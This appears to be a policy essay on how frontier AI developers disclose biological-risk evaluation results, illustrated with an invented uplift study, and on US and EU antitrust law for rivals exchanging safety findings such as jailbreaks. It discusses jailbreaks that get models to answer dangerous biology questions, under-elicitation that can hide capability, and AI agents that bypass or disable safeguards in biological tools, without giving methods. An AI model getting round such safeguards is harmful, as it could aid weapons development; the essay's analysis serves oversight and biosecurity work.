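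Cedar recruits 120 graduates with no laboratory training in biology and randomly assigns them to two groups of 60. Both groups can search the internet, and one can also use the model without its usual safeguards. Over two days, the participants plan and troubleshoot a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Biologists mark the work out of 100 without knowing which group produced it. The group with the model averages 48 and the other averages 30, a difference of 18 points (95% confidence interval 11 to 25) that is unlikely to be due to chance.

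Cedar can publish its research question if the wording doesn't reveal the threat model. It can also publish the number of participants, their education and the outline of the design. The 18-point difference is a main finding, so by default Cedar publishes it with the comparison group's score. Cedar should also publish the study's limitations, including the chance that the harmless procedure is easier than the dangerous one.

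The full threat model goes to trusted networks. It would identify the pathogen Cedar considered, the kind of group that might try to produce it, and the points where that group would probably fail without help. But if the pathogen could cause a pandemic, Cedar should keep most of this to itself.

The detailed analysis also goes to trusted networks. Suppose the procedure had eight stages, and the model raised scores by 60 points at one stage and by 12 points at each of the other seven. The average gain is still 18, but an attacker could learn from the breakdown where the model helps most. Another developer could learn which test to run before its next release, which is why the Forum includes developers in this audience.

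Cedar's staff spent 300 hours getting the best performance out of the model by giving it software tools and training it further. Evaluators call this elicitation. Cedar may publish the number of hours and that the model had tools, but it shares the details only with trusted networks or keeps them private.

The tasks and marking scheme are a private dataset, so only the developers, evaluators and security agencies that need them have access. Cedar could use the Forum's exception to share them with another member firm so that it can repeat the study, but the exception doesn't cover the data Cedar used for the extra training.

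The public therefore learns that the model helped novices by 18 points on a test whose contents and most important stage are secret. It is hard to say whether that is alarming. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the danger level its members had roughly converged on by May 2025. A model reaches it by "significantly enabling" people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has agreed on what "significantly" means and that a single test is unlikely to settle the matter.

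The companies also used different baselines. In their published thresholds of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with current public research and tools. If Cedar had limited its comparison group to what was available in 2021, that group would probably have scored below 30 and the model's contribution would have looked larger. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. Because crossing the threshold is a reason to publish less, how much the public sees depends partly on the baseline each company chooses.

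### Jailbreaks under two sets of advice

Suppose one of Cedar's testers also finds a jailbreak that gets the released model to answer the same dangerous questions. Under the tiers, Cedar should keep the jailbreak out of trusted networks, which include other developers. Yet when the Frontier Model Forum announced the agreement ten days later, it listed jailbreaks among its examples of what members could share. By February 2026, according to the Forum, the firms had exchanged "jailbreak repositories".

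There are several ways to reconcile the two. The tiers allow a vulnerability to be shared with anyone for whom it is "decision relevant". The Forum gives the developer, the deployer, the evaluator and national security groups as examples, but doesn't present the list as complete. A competitor whose own model may fail in the same way could also qualify, because it has to decide how to respond. Alternatively, the repositories might consist of jailbreaks that no longer work on the sender's model, since the tiers permit wider sharing after a vulnerability is fixed.

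The tiers give the Forum as an example of a trusted network. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the Forum regards its own channel, where a contract binds six firms, as safer than an ordinary trusted network.

The most natural reading treats competitors as parties with a decision to make. Under this reading, a company sensibly tells only those who may have to repair something. But the Frontier Model Forum has not publicly adopted it. In May 2026 the Forum again gave jailbreaks as an example of shareable information and did not mention the tiers. A cautious lawyer at Cedar could still cite the March 2025 advice as a reason to say nothing. The tiers do let Cedar tell a trusted network that a model is exploitable without naming the model or describing the method, but another developer can't repair anything with that information alone.

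The Frontier Model Forum's later work on safeguards leans towards sharing. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) counts secure information-sharing networks as a safeguard in their own right. It recommends using them to share information about known vulnerabilities and misuse techniques that people have tried in practice. It also suggests that AI developers share threat intelligence to help companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests better. The tiers don't mention those companies as part of a trusted network.

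The same document contains public tables of safeguards and their limitations, from refusal training to account monitoring. The Forum evidently considers it safe to publish a method's general weaknesses, but it treats the specific way to defeat a particular product as sensitive. This distinction is easier to apply than the tiers' distinction between trusted networks and those who must act.

### The dispute over elicitation

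The Frontier Model Forum records a clear split on only one item, elicitation, which means enhancing a model for testing. Many experts wanted companies to publish how they had done this, but the Forum found too little consensus to include it in the public tier. Under a precautionary scheme, such disagreement leads to restriction. The Forum's document is unclear about how much companies may publish, because its summary table reserves even "high-level" enhancements for trusted networks, while a footnote allows companies to publish general principles and the hours they spent.

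The case for publication is that a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the company didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which single techniques, such as giving a model tools or having it reason in steps, raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A company that skipped such techniques could honestly report a reassuring score for a dangerous model. Readers who don't know how hard the company tried therefore have little reason to trust a claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

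However, a good method for drawing out a model's full capabilities is also useful to attackers, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can modify. This concern is reasonable, but it applies much more to working instructions than to a list of the techniques a company used.

STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, starts from the opposite default. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, some from frontier AI companies, and developed 28 criteria. To fully satisfy the criterion on elicitation, a company must describe its prompts, tools, extra training data and computing limits in considerable detail. It may leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report.

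Companies would often withhold the same details under either scheme, but only STREAM gives the public an outsider's judgment of whether the withheld method was adequate. Under the Forum's tiers, a company can show its method to a trusted researcher, and the public may never learn what the researcher concluded. The value of the judgment published under STREAM depends on the outsider's independence and on how much the company chose to show.

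Companies sometimes test a model under severe time pressure just before release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that a wider pool of reviewers could suggest improvements to the methods, which is also a practical reason to let more people read the results.

The two approaches probably differ most on uplift studies. STREAM's scoring doesn't cover them, but in preliminary guidance McCaslin and colleagues advise evaluators to disclose as much about the task as is feasible given information hazards. That includes how they chose the task, why they measured performance as they did and whether they consulted specialists. Cedar could cover all three points in a page without identifying a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum would share the detailed methods of such studies only within trusted networks or keep them private, although in its thresholds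 brief it calls uplift studies well suited to showing whether a model helps non-experts troubleshoot weapons-related protocols.

### Less evidence when the danger is greater

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that if tests show a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. This is a sensible way to limit hazards, but it gives outsiders the least information when they most need it, because the company may be about to sell a model that it believes could help novices make progress towards a biological weapon.

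When a company says its model is dangerous, few people will demand detailed proof, because the admission is inconvenient for the company. It therefore has less need to publish hazardous test results. Outsiders do need evidence that the safeguards work, but that evidence carries a different risk, since a full account of how testers attacked the safeguards would help future attackers.

The tiers do not address models that have crossed one danger threshold but not the next, and Anthropic places its recent models in this group. Crossing the lower threshold is a reason to publish less, but some experts want more openness about claims that a model lacks a capability, which include the claim that it falls short of the higher threshold. Some of the same test results may be relevant to both judgements. This will become the normal situation for leading developers, since every model that approaches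 a higher threshold will already have passed the lower one.

Companies can publish some useful evidence about their biological tests that would give an attacker almost no help. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to report how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about the risk. They also ask what results would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether the company had registered this in advance.

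The Forum's tiers include no such items, so a company could follow the advice completely and publish none of them. The answers would help outsiders judge whether a company made its decision carefully. This matters for any firm that tests its own products, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning. The answers would not show whether the decision was right, and the public would still depend on people who had seen the unpublished material to judge that.

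### No revision by autumn 2026

The Frontier Model Forum said in March 2025 that the tiers might change as models advanced. As of September 2026, its publications page listed no new version of the tiers or of the briefs on thresholds and safeguards.

The closest thing to an update is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), a brief on general-purpose models that operate specialised biological software. It refers readers to the 2025 briefs on thresholds and safeguards and does not change the tiers, but it describes a kind of finding that does not fit them well. An AI agent, meaning a model that can carry out a series of steps on its own, might restore an ability that a biological tool's maker had deliberately removed, or find a way around limits on access to the tool. The Forum cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools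 are unlikely to be enough, because agents may bypass or disable them.

The toolmaker, which may be a university laboratory, would need to know about such a weakness. The tiers don't list toolmakers among those who should be told about a vulnerability, though they would surely count as people with a decision to make, and the July brief calls for them to take part in coordination. A member firm could presumably warn the toolmaker about a weakness the firm had found itself, but probably not about one it had learned of from a competitor through the Forum's channel.

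## How US antitrust law treats safety exchanges between rivals

After a member firm decides that a biological finding is safe to send to its competitors, its lawyers still have to decide whether sending it is legal. Antitrust law protects competition by limiting arrangements between rival companies, which can include exchanges of confidential information. The Forum's six members compete for many of the same customers, and they exchange secrets through a body that they fund and govern. American courts have judged similar exchanges through trade associations since the 1920s, usually because someone suspected the members of keeping prices up.

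### What Section 1 prohibits, and who can sue

The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" between American states or with other countries. Taken literally, this would forbid most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must also prove that there was an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that a developer that decides on its own to pause work on a model is unlikely to break Section 1. The Forum's members signed a contract, so they could hardly use that defence for the exchange itself and would have to show that the contract is reasonable.

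Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", mainly those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Defendants cannot excuse these agreements by pointing to good results. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff first has to show real harm, such as higher prices, lower quality or slower innovation. The defendants can then argue that the agreement also has benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have produced them too. Courts normally apply the rule of reason to an exchange of information, unless it is part of a scheme to fix prices or restrict output.

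The rule of reason limits how a defendant can use public safety to justify an agreement between rivals. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the rule does not let a defendant argue that competition itself is harmful. An AI company therefore could not justify an agreement by arguing that a race between developers is dangerous. It could argue that exchanging jailbreaks improves quality by letting each firm sell a safer product. That argument fits most of what the Forum describes, but it is weaker for a safeguard that customers dislike, such as one that also blocks legitimate virology.

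The Justice Department can bring criminal or civil cases under the act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and businesses and individuals can sue for themselves. These private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases, according to an FTC statement that Felstead cites, and those who win can usually recover three times their loss. Companies therefore risk being sued even under a friendly administration. In September 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers had sued several AI companies.

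Lawsuits are expensive even for defendants who win. The plaintiffs' lawyers could also demand records of the exchange, presumably under a court order limiting who may read them. Unlike price lists, those records might include hazardous content such as working jailbreaks and biological test material.

Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation would probably survive the rule of reason, but that legal uncertainty alone may deter companies from trying it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the public debate suggests. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their failures private, and legal advice is a convenient explanation that outsiders can rarely test.

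### Competitively sensitive information and the leading cases

Information is competitively sensitive if knowing it would let a company compete less hard. Felstead gives future prices, product strategies and data about particular customers as examples. A company that knows its rival won't launch anything before spring has less reason to hurry its own product or cut its price, so customers can lose out even if neither company has promised anything.

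The age and detail of the information also affect whether an exchange is lawful. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, proposes in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the agencies presume an exchange lawful if the information is not strategic, is old enough and combines data from several firms. Information about a biological jailbreak is not strategic, but it is usually recent and specific to one firm. To repair their models, developers need the exact method of a jailbreak that still works. Delaying or aggregating the information, the usual ways to make an exchange legally safe, would therefore make this one pointless, so its legality has to rest mainly on what kind of information is shared.

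The Supreme Court set the early limits on information sharing between rivals in cases about building materials. In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), hardwood producers sent their association detailed reports on sales, prices, stocks and output. The association circulated the figures with warnings against overproduction, and the Court found this illegal. In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), the Court allowed an association to distribute average costs and figures on past sales, which it also made widely available, finding no agreement to control prices or output.

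On the same day, the Court decided *Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association v. United States* (1925), which bears more directly on suspicious users. Cement makers had shared information about builders who ordered more cement than a job needed to exploit a fixed price. The Court allowed this because sellers may protect themselves against fraud. By analogy, AI developers could warn one another about an account that uses disguises to get dangerous answers. The analogy is limited because the cement makers had not agreed on how to treat the customers they discussed. If developers jointly decided to ban a user, that user could accuse them of a boycott. It would be much safer for each developer to read the warning and make its own decision.

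*United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) shows how little agreement a plaintiff needs to prove. Makers of cardboard boxes told one another, when asked, the latest price they had quoted to a particular customer. The Court found a violation even though they had not promised to match those prices, because a few sellers dominated the market and the exchange tended to stabilize prices. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), competitors had telephoned one another to confirm quoted prices. The Court held that a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent. It also observed that exchanging information does not always harm competition and can make markets more efficient, so courts do not automatically condemn such exchanges.

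A federal appeals court applied these ideas to pay in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), letting an employee sue oil companies that had exchanged detailed salary data. The court considered how concentrated the market was, how current and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them. Most of these factors weigh against the Forum's members, because they are few and large and the information they share is current, specific and secret. Their strongest argument is that a jailbreak reveals nothing about prices, pay or output.

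Cooperation on safety can still be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers and their trade association of using a pact on sharing research on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop them. The companies settled without a trial, and the settlement restricted their exchange of confidential research on the subject. The government objected that the pact slowed improvements. An exchange of jailbreaks that leads every recipient to repair its model speeds them up. But if the members agreed not to adopt a stronger safeguard until all were ready, they would come close to what the carmakers allegedly did.

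### Which of the Forum's precautions help

The Frontier Model Forum says the legal arrangements behind the agreement ensure antitrust compliance. That is the Forum's own judgment, and a court would look at what the firms actually exchanged.

Limiting the subject matter probably lowers the antitrust risk most. None of the three permitted categories covers prices, sales or business plans, so most reports should contain little that a company could use to compete less. The March 2025 announcement first used the looser term "capability advances", which could include ordinary product improvements. The definition of capabilities of concern that followed was narrower.

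Even a report within the categories can contain sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* lists safety classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous questions or answers, among the items the exchange is meant to handle. It says most shared material is technical, but some may include online identifiers, users' prompts and limited usage data. The notice describes these as information the Forum itself collects from members, so its staff or systems handle at least some user data. A suspected attacker is also a developer's customer, which is a reason to share only the information about them that the recipient needs.

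Findings about unreleased models raise a similar problem, because a competitor can learn from a test result how strong the next product will be. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released models. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally favours light regulation, cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may deter companies from going further. This would be a serious loss for biosecurity, since a warning is most useful when the recipient can still strengthen its safeguards before release.

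Limits on how a report is used help less than limits on what it covers. Use limits are evidence of a legitimate purpose, and they give a recipient's staff a clear reason to keep a report away from the sales department. But the box makers lost their case even though they had never promised to use the information in any particular way. Restricting use adds little legal protection if a report cannot affect competition, and if it can, the sender has no good way to check that the recipient obeys. The restriction matters most for mixed reports, such as one that describes both a jailbreak and the new safeguard that will stop it.

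Lawyers can remove dates, customer names and product plans from a report before the company shares it. They can also keep records of why the company shared it, which would help in a criminal case, where the government must prove intent. But their approval is not a defence in a civil suit if the exchange turns out to harm competition.

Using an intermediary such as the Forum lowers the risk only if the intermediary filters what it passes on. The hardwood producers lost their case even though they exchanged their figures through an association. The Justice Department raised a similar problem more recently in litigation over RealPage, whose software suggests rents to landlords. According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, the department claimed that landlords were supplying real-time, non-public data to train the company's pricing model. The Forum could remove the sender's name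 and any hint of the sender's plans, but it has not said whether it does. Removing the name could also make the information less useful, because the recipient may need to ask the sender how the jailbreak works.

The Forum's small membership creates a different risk. CEI, a free-market think tank, quotes a proposal to withhold antitrust protection from collaborations that exclude others without a technical or investment-based reason. An outside developer might complain that the six largest firms share warnings that make their own products safer while leaving the outside developer's customers exposed. The Forum could reply that it admits only firms that meet its safety conditions, and that each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Both answers are reasonable, and the Forum's plan to try sharing with non-members would strengthen them.

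### Four exchanges compared

The risk ratings in this table are inferences from the cases above.

| What a firm shares | How it could affect competition | Likely antitrust risk | Does the 2015 cyber-sharing law protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biological jailbreak | Very little, if the report leaves out product plans | Low | Doubtful |
| A biological test dataset | It could become a joint condition for releasing models | Low for the data, higher for a joint rule | Almost certainly not |
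| Signs that a rival is copying a model | It could help the firms act together against cheaper competitors | Moderate | Arguable in some cases |
| A planned release date | It tells rivals when they can relax | High | No |

A company sharing a jailbreak should describe the method and leave out any future plans for the product. If the jailbreak affects a model the company has not released, the company can often describe the method without mentioning that model.

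A test dataset is research material, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research some protection by guaranteeing that courts will apply the rule of reason to it. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture can also limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. The act covers the exchange of research information, and Felstead thinks it would probably protect companies that jointly develop red-teaming methods or swap technical benchmarks. The act would be a poor fit for a warning about a suspicious account, which is hardly research. The government publishes a notice of each filing, and the Forum has not mentioned a filing in its public accounts of its legal protections.

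The dataset becomes legally riskier if companies agree on what to do with the results. Suppose six developers adopt the same biology test and promise not to release any model that fails it. Felstead discusses a similar scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, in which developers would pause some of their work after one of them found a dangerous capability. A contract to do this could count as an agreement to restrict output, which courts usually condemn outright. Having an independent auditor apply objective tests would give the companies a better argument that the rule of reason should apply. The exchange is much easier to defend if one company only reports a worrying result and each of the others decides independently how to respond.

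Independent reporting describes the Forum's channel in use for only one subject, the copying of models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the report that City AM relayed, appeared on 6 April. It relied on unnamed sources, who said the three firms were trying to detect distillation that broke their terms of service.

The companies can compare themselves to the cement makers, since they too are protecting themselves from customers who break the rules. But the suspected copiers are also competitors, and often charge less, so a plaintiff could argue that the leading firms had joined forces to keep cheap models off the market. The exchange is easiest to defend while it covers only technical signs, such as patterns of questions from fake accounts. If the firms agreed on which customers to cut off, or on common terms of service, the plaintiff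 would have a much stronger case.

Ten days after the report, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said that his team wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quotes him as saying that the team discussed the issue every day. A week later, the White House science office promised to promote wider information sharing among American developers to stop the copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The two responses are compatible, but a company's lawyer could not tell from them which information sharing antitrust law allows. In June, Meserole told Congress that clearer guidance would be especially valuable on distillation.

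A planned release date carries the most antitrust risk of any item in the table, even though it contains no technical secret. If rivals agreed on their release dates, a court could treat the agreement as restricting output. Sharing the dates without agreeing on them would still reduce the pressure to launch, with little safety benefit to offset that harm. Companies sometimes need to coordinate when one of them will publish a vulnerability that affects them all, but they can do that without disclosing when they will release their next models.

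### Why the protection for cyber threats leaves biology out

Companies that exchange information about cyberattacks used to have similar worries. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate cybersecurity sharing. They reasoned that information about cyber threats is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning applies well to information about a biological jailbreak, but their statement is about cybersecurity and does not bind private plaintiffs.

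Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which states that private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. Unlike the agencies' statement, this exemption also protects companies against private antitrust suits. The act's text, reproduced in Felstead, limits the exemption to threats against information systems or the information they hold.

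Most biological findings, such as evidence from an uplift study that a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work, do not involve an attack on a computer. The exemption could apply if someone broke into a vetted scientist's account to use a restricted model, or tried to steal a model with dangerous biological abilities. It would apply because of the break-in, regardless of what the intruder planned to do.

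Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The act's definition of a threat indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, and a company could argue that a biology filter is such a control. But the act defines security controls as measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, and a filter that stops a model from answering dangerous questions protects people outside the system. The act also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, which may cover many chatbot jailbreaks. The same exclusion could affect sharing information about distillation, although the use of fake accounts and stolen passwords would strengthen the case for protection.

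Even for cyber threats, the act does not allow competitors to exchange customer lists, prices or information about future competitive planning. A release date would therefore be unprotected even in an otherwise legitimate warning.

This protection has become unreliable. The act lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse since. A short-term funding bill then moved its expiry to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, but by early November the standoff had lasted more than a year (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in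 Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

As of 23 November 2026, the act was still due to expire on 11 December. If it lapses again, companies will keep its protection for exchanges they have already made but will need to defend new ones under ordinary antitrust law. Biological findings would lose little protection, because the act hardly covered them. Members might still become more cautious about the whole channel, since the same people and contract handle both kinds of threat.

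### Guidelines withdrawn and not replaced

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC also published general guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. The agencies considered exchanging current or future plans more worrying than exchanging old data, and individual companies' figures more worrying than combined ones. They also said they would apply the rule of reason to some otherwise forbidden agreements if a beneficial collaboration reasonably needed them.

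The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, a law firm's note to clients, the agencies said the guidelines were no longer reliable for modern markets. They advised companies to consult the statutes and case law instead, according to the American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026). The withdrawal came during the year in which the Frontier Model Forum and its members' lawyers were working out the Forum's agreement, so they had to finish it without the guidelines.

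The Forum's members mainly lost a public explanation of how the enforcers think, which their lawyers could have cited when approving a report. The guidelines also offered "safety zones", within which the agencies would ordinarily presume a collaboration lawful if the participants held no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped the leading AI developers. An older safety zone for health-care surveys, which ITIF wants the agencies to restore, relied on old and combined data.

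Nothing had replaced the guidelines by July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still under way. The agencies had opened a public inquiry on 23 February 2026, and the Justice Department listed information and data sharing among the subjects that might need guidance. Meanwhile enforcement continued, and *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, noted that the agencies were still concentrating on exchanges of sensitive information. In September a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Companies can already request a "business review letter", in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge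 a proposed arrangement, but they would have to describe the arrangement to get one.

### European Union rules

Companies that sell their models in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements and looser "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and the EU's highest court held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting between competitors can be enough. An agreement that restricts competition may still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies must judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal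 minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the scheme. Technical cooperation that limits how far companies improve safety is therefore no less legally risky in Europe than in the United States, but an exchange of jailbreaks that leaves every company free to build stronger safeguards should be much easier to defend.

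## Proposals for an antitrust exemption and the 2026 dispute over them

American antitrust law probably lets frontier AI developers exchange biological findings, but Congress and the enforcement agencies have not said so outright. Since 2025, policy groups and legislators have proposed safe harbours, which protect defined conduct from liability. The later proposals would also let developers agree to delay their models, and by autumn 2026 most of the public argument was about such agreements.

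### From a draft clause to a bill

The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, had drafted an exemption by 30 May 2025. Felstead, who supports the idea, quotes its main clause, which would let companies exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. The clause resembles the exemption in the 2015 cyber-sharing law but does not require a threat to a computer system. That requirement excludes most biological findings from the 2015 law. The clause does not name biological weapons, mention delaying a model or require companies to notify anyone. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop conduct that would break antitrust law without the exemption, so the draft would mainly have protected companies from damages and prosecution.

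In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered a longer version as an amendment, apparently to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) lists six risks, the first being that AI could substantially help someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons. The amendment would also have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, if they first notified the Attorney General and the FTC in writing. There is no sign that the House adopted it.

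Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The headline describes them only as seeking one, so the provision may not have survived later negotiations. It is not established whether the exemption named biological weapons, covered delays or required notice.

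Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a separate bill on 23 July, and Latta introduced it in the House with the Democrat George Whitesides. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) keeps most of Latta's list but moves the theft and copying of models by hostile states from fifth place to first. A summary sheet, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is mostly about Chinese distillation and cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The sheet doesn't mention biological weapons, but the sponsors' press release, the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), includes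 them among the key provisions. The release quotes only one member of the Frontier Model Forum, Google, in support of the bill.

In August, Tim Schnabel, the president of the Law Reform Institute, and his co-author, Crane, published the fullest public defence of the bill, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, in Just Security. They disclosed that the institute had advised the offices of the bill's sponsors.

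### What the July bill would permit

The bill would protect two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information or assistance relating to a listed risk without notifying the government, provided they did so in good faith and only to deal with that risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce such a risk, but they would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction.

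The first part would suit biological findings well. It covers a jailbreak that elicits help with a biological weapon, as well as the result of an uplift study. A study that found no uplift should also qualify, because "evaluating" and "testing" a risk are protected purposes. A warning about a user who patiently plans an attack without tricking the model should qualify too, a case that fits the 2025 agreement's definition of threats poorly. The protection is open to any organisation outside the federal government, so a developer could warn a university that makes biological software or a small competitor outside the Forum.

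The bill would leave in place several obstacles to sharing that are unrelated to antitrust law. It contains no rule on users' personal details, unlike the 2015 law, and does not release companies from confidentiality contracts. An American exemption would also give no protection under European competition law. The exchange clause does not permit boycotts, so a joint decision to refuse a suspicious customer would remain risky.

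The protection has conditions. "Exclusive" means that no more than an insubstantial part of an action may serve another purpose. A report that helps the recipient block more dangerous questions and fewer legitimate ones would be hard to judge by this test, because the improvement is partly commercial. A company that receives information must also have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. Because the exemption is an affirmative defence, the company has to prove its good faith and its purpose. A court may need to examine emails and witnesses to decide that, so a company could win and still go through much of an expensive lawsuit.

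Suppose Alder, the invented developer that sent a jailbreak report to its competitor Birch, finds that an unreleased model gives novices real help with a dangerous procedure. Alder could tell Birch without notifying anyone else. If Birch then decided independently to hold back its own model, there would be no agreement and no need for an exemption. If the two agreed that neither would release a model for eight weeks, they would have to notify the Justice Department first. They could begin the delay the same day, because the bill requires no waiting period or approval, and it does not limit how long a delay can last.

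The department would have to keep the notice confidential and could use it only to decide whether to seek a court order. Confidentiality makes sense for a document that may describe a biological hazard, but it also means customers might never learn that two competitors had agreed not to launch.

The government could ask a court to stop an arrangement that violates antitrust law if the companies fail to prove their defence, or if the arrangement would probably increase the listed risks overall. It might use the second ground against a delay that let a less careful developer take the lead. It could not use that ground against companies that merely stored a shared collection of jailbreaks carelessly, because careless storage does not violate antitrust law.

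The July bill protects companies more than Latta's June amendment, which covered exchanges of information for coordinating a delay but did not clearly cover the agreement itself. The amendment also denied protection whenever the Attorney General or the FTC determined that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition, whereas the bill requires the government to persuade a court.

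### Routes that need no new law

A company that wants reassurance now can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. According to Felstead, the department generally gives one of three answers: it does not presently intend to sue, it declines to say, or it will sue. The first answer does not prevent the department from suing later, and the second could leave a company more worried than before. The FTC offers advisory opinions for a similar purpose. Schnabel and Crane object that both procedures often take months.

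Waiting months for a letter would be far too long for an urgent warning about a jailbreak. But the Forum could request one letter covering the whole 2025 agreement, which had been in place for 20 months by the end of November 2026. It could describe the categories of information and the handling rules without disclosing any findings. No AI developer appears to have requested a letter by late 2025, when Felstead was writing. Felstead suggests that companies may fear an inconclusive answer and an investigation.

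The agencies could also write new guidance for everyone. They took comments until 24 April 2026 on replacing the withdrawn collaboration guidelines, and CEI asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. Its proposal would include problems such as hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. It would therefore cover much of ordinary product development, making it harder to defend than one limited to biological weapons risks.

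Standards bodies are another possibility. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for their work on developing standards, as it does for joint research. Such a body could write a common biology test or a scale for rating biological jailbreaks, but it would be a poor channel for urgently sending a working jailbreak to several companies.

Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President approve voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives companies that carry them out a defence against antitrust claims. An exchange set up this way would be under much firmer government direction than the Forum's channel is now.

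| Proposal | Conduct protected | Biological weapons named? | Limits and notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Reform Institute draft, May 2025 | Exchanging information or assistance about frontier model risks | Not in the main clause | Safety purpose; agencies can seek a court order; no notice |
| Latta amendment, June 2026 | The same, including exchanges to coordinate a delay | Yes | Exclusive purpose; notice to the Attorney General and FTC before a delay |
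| Senators' defence provision, 2026 | A "narrow" exemption | Not established | Not established |
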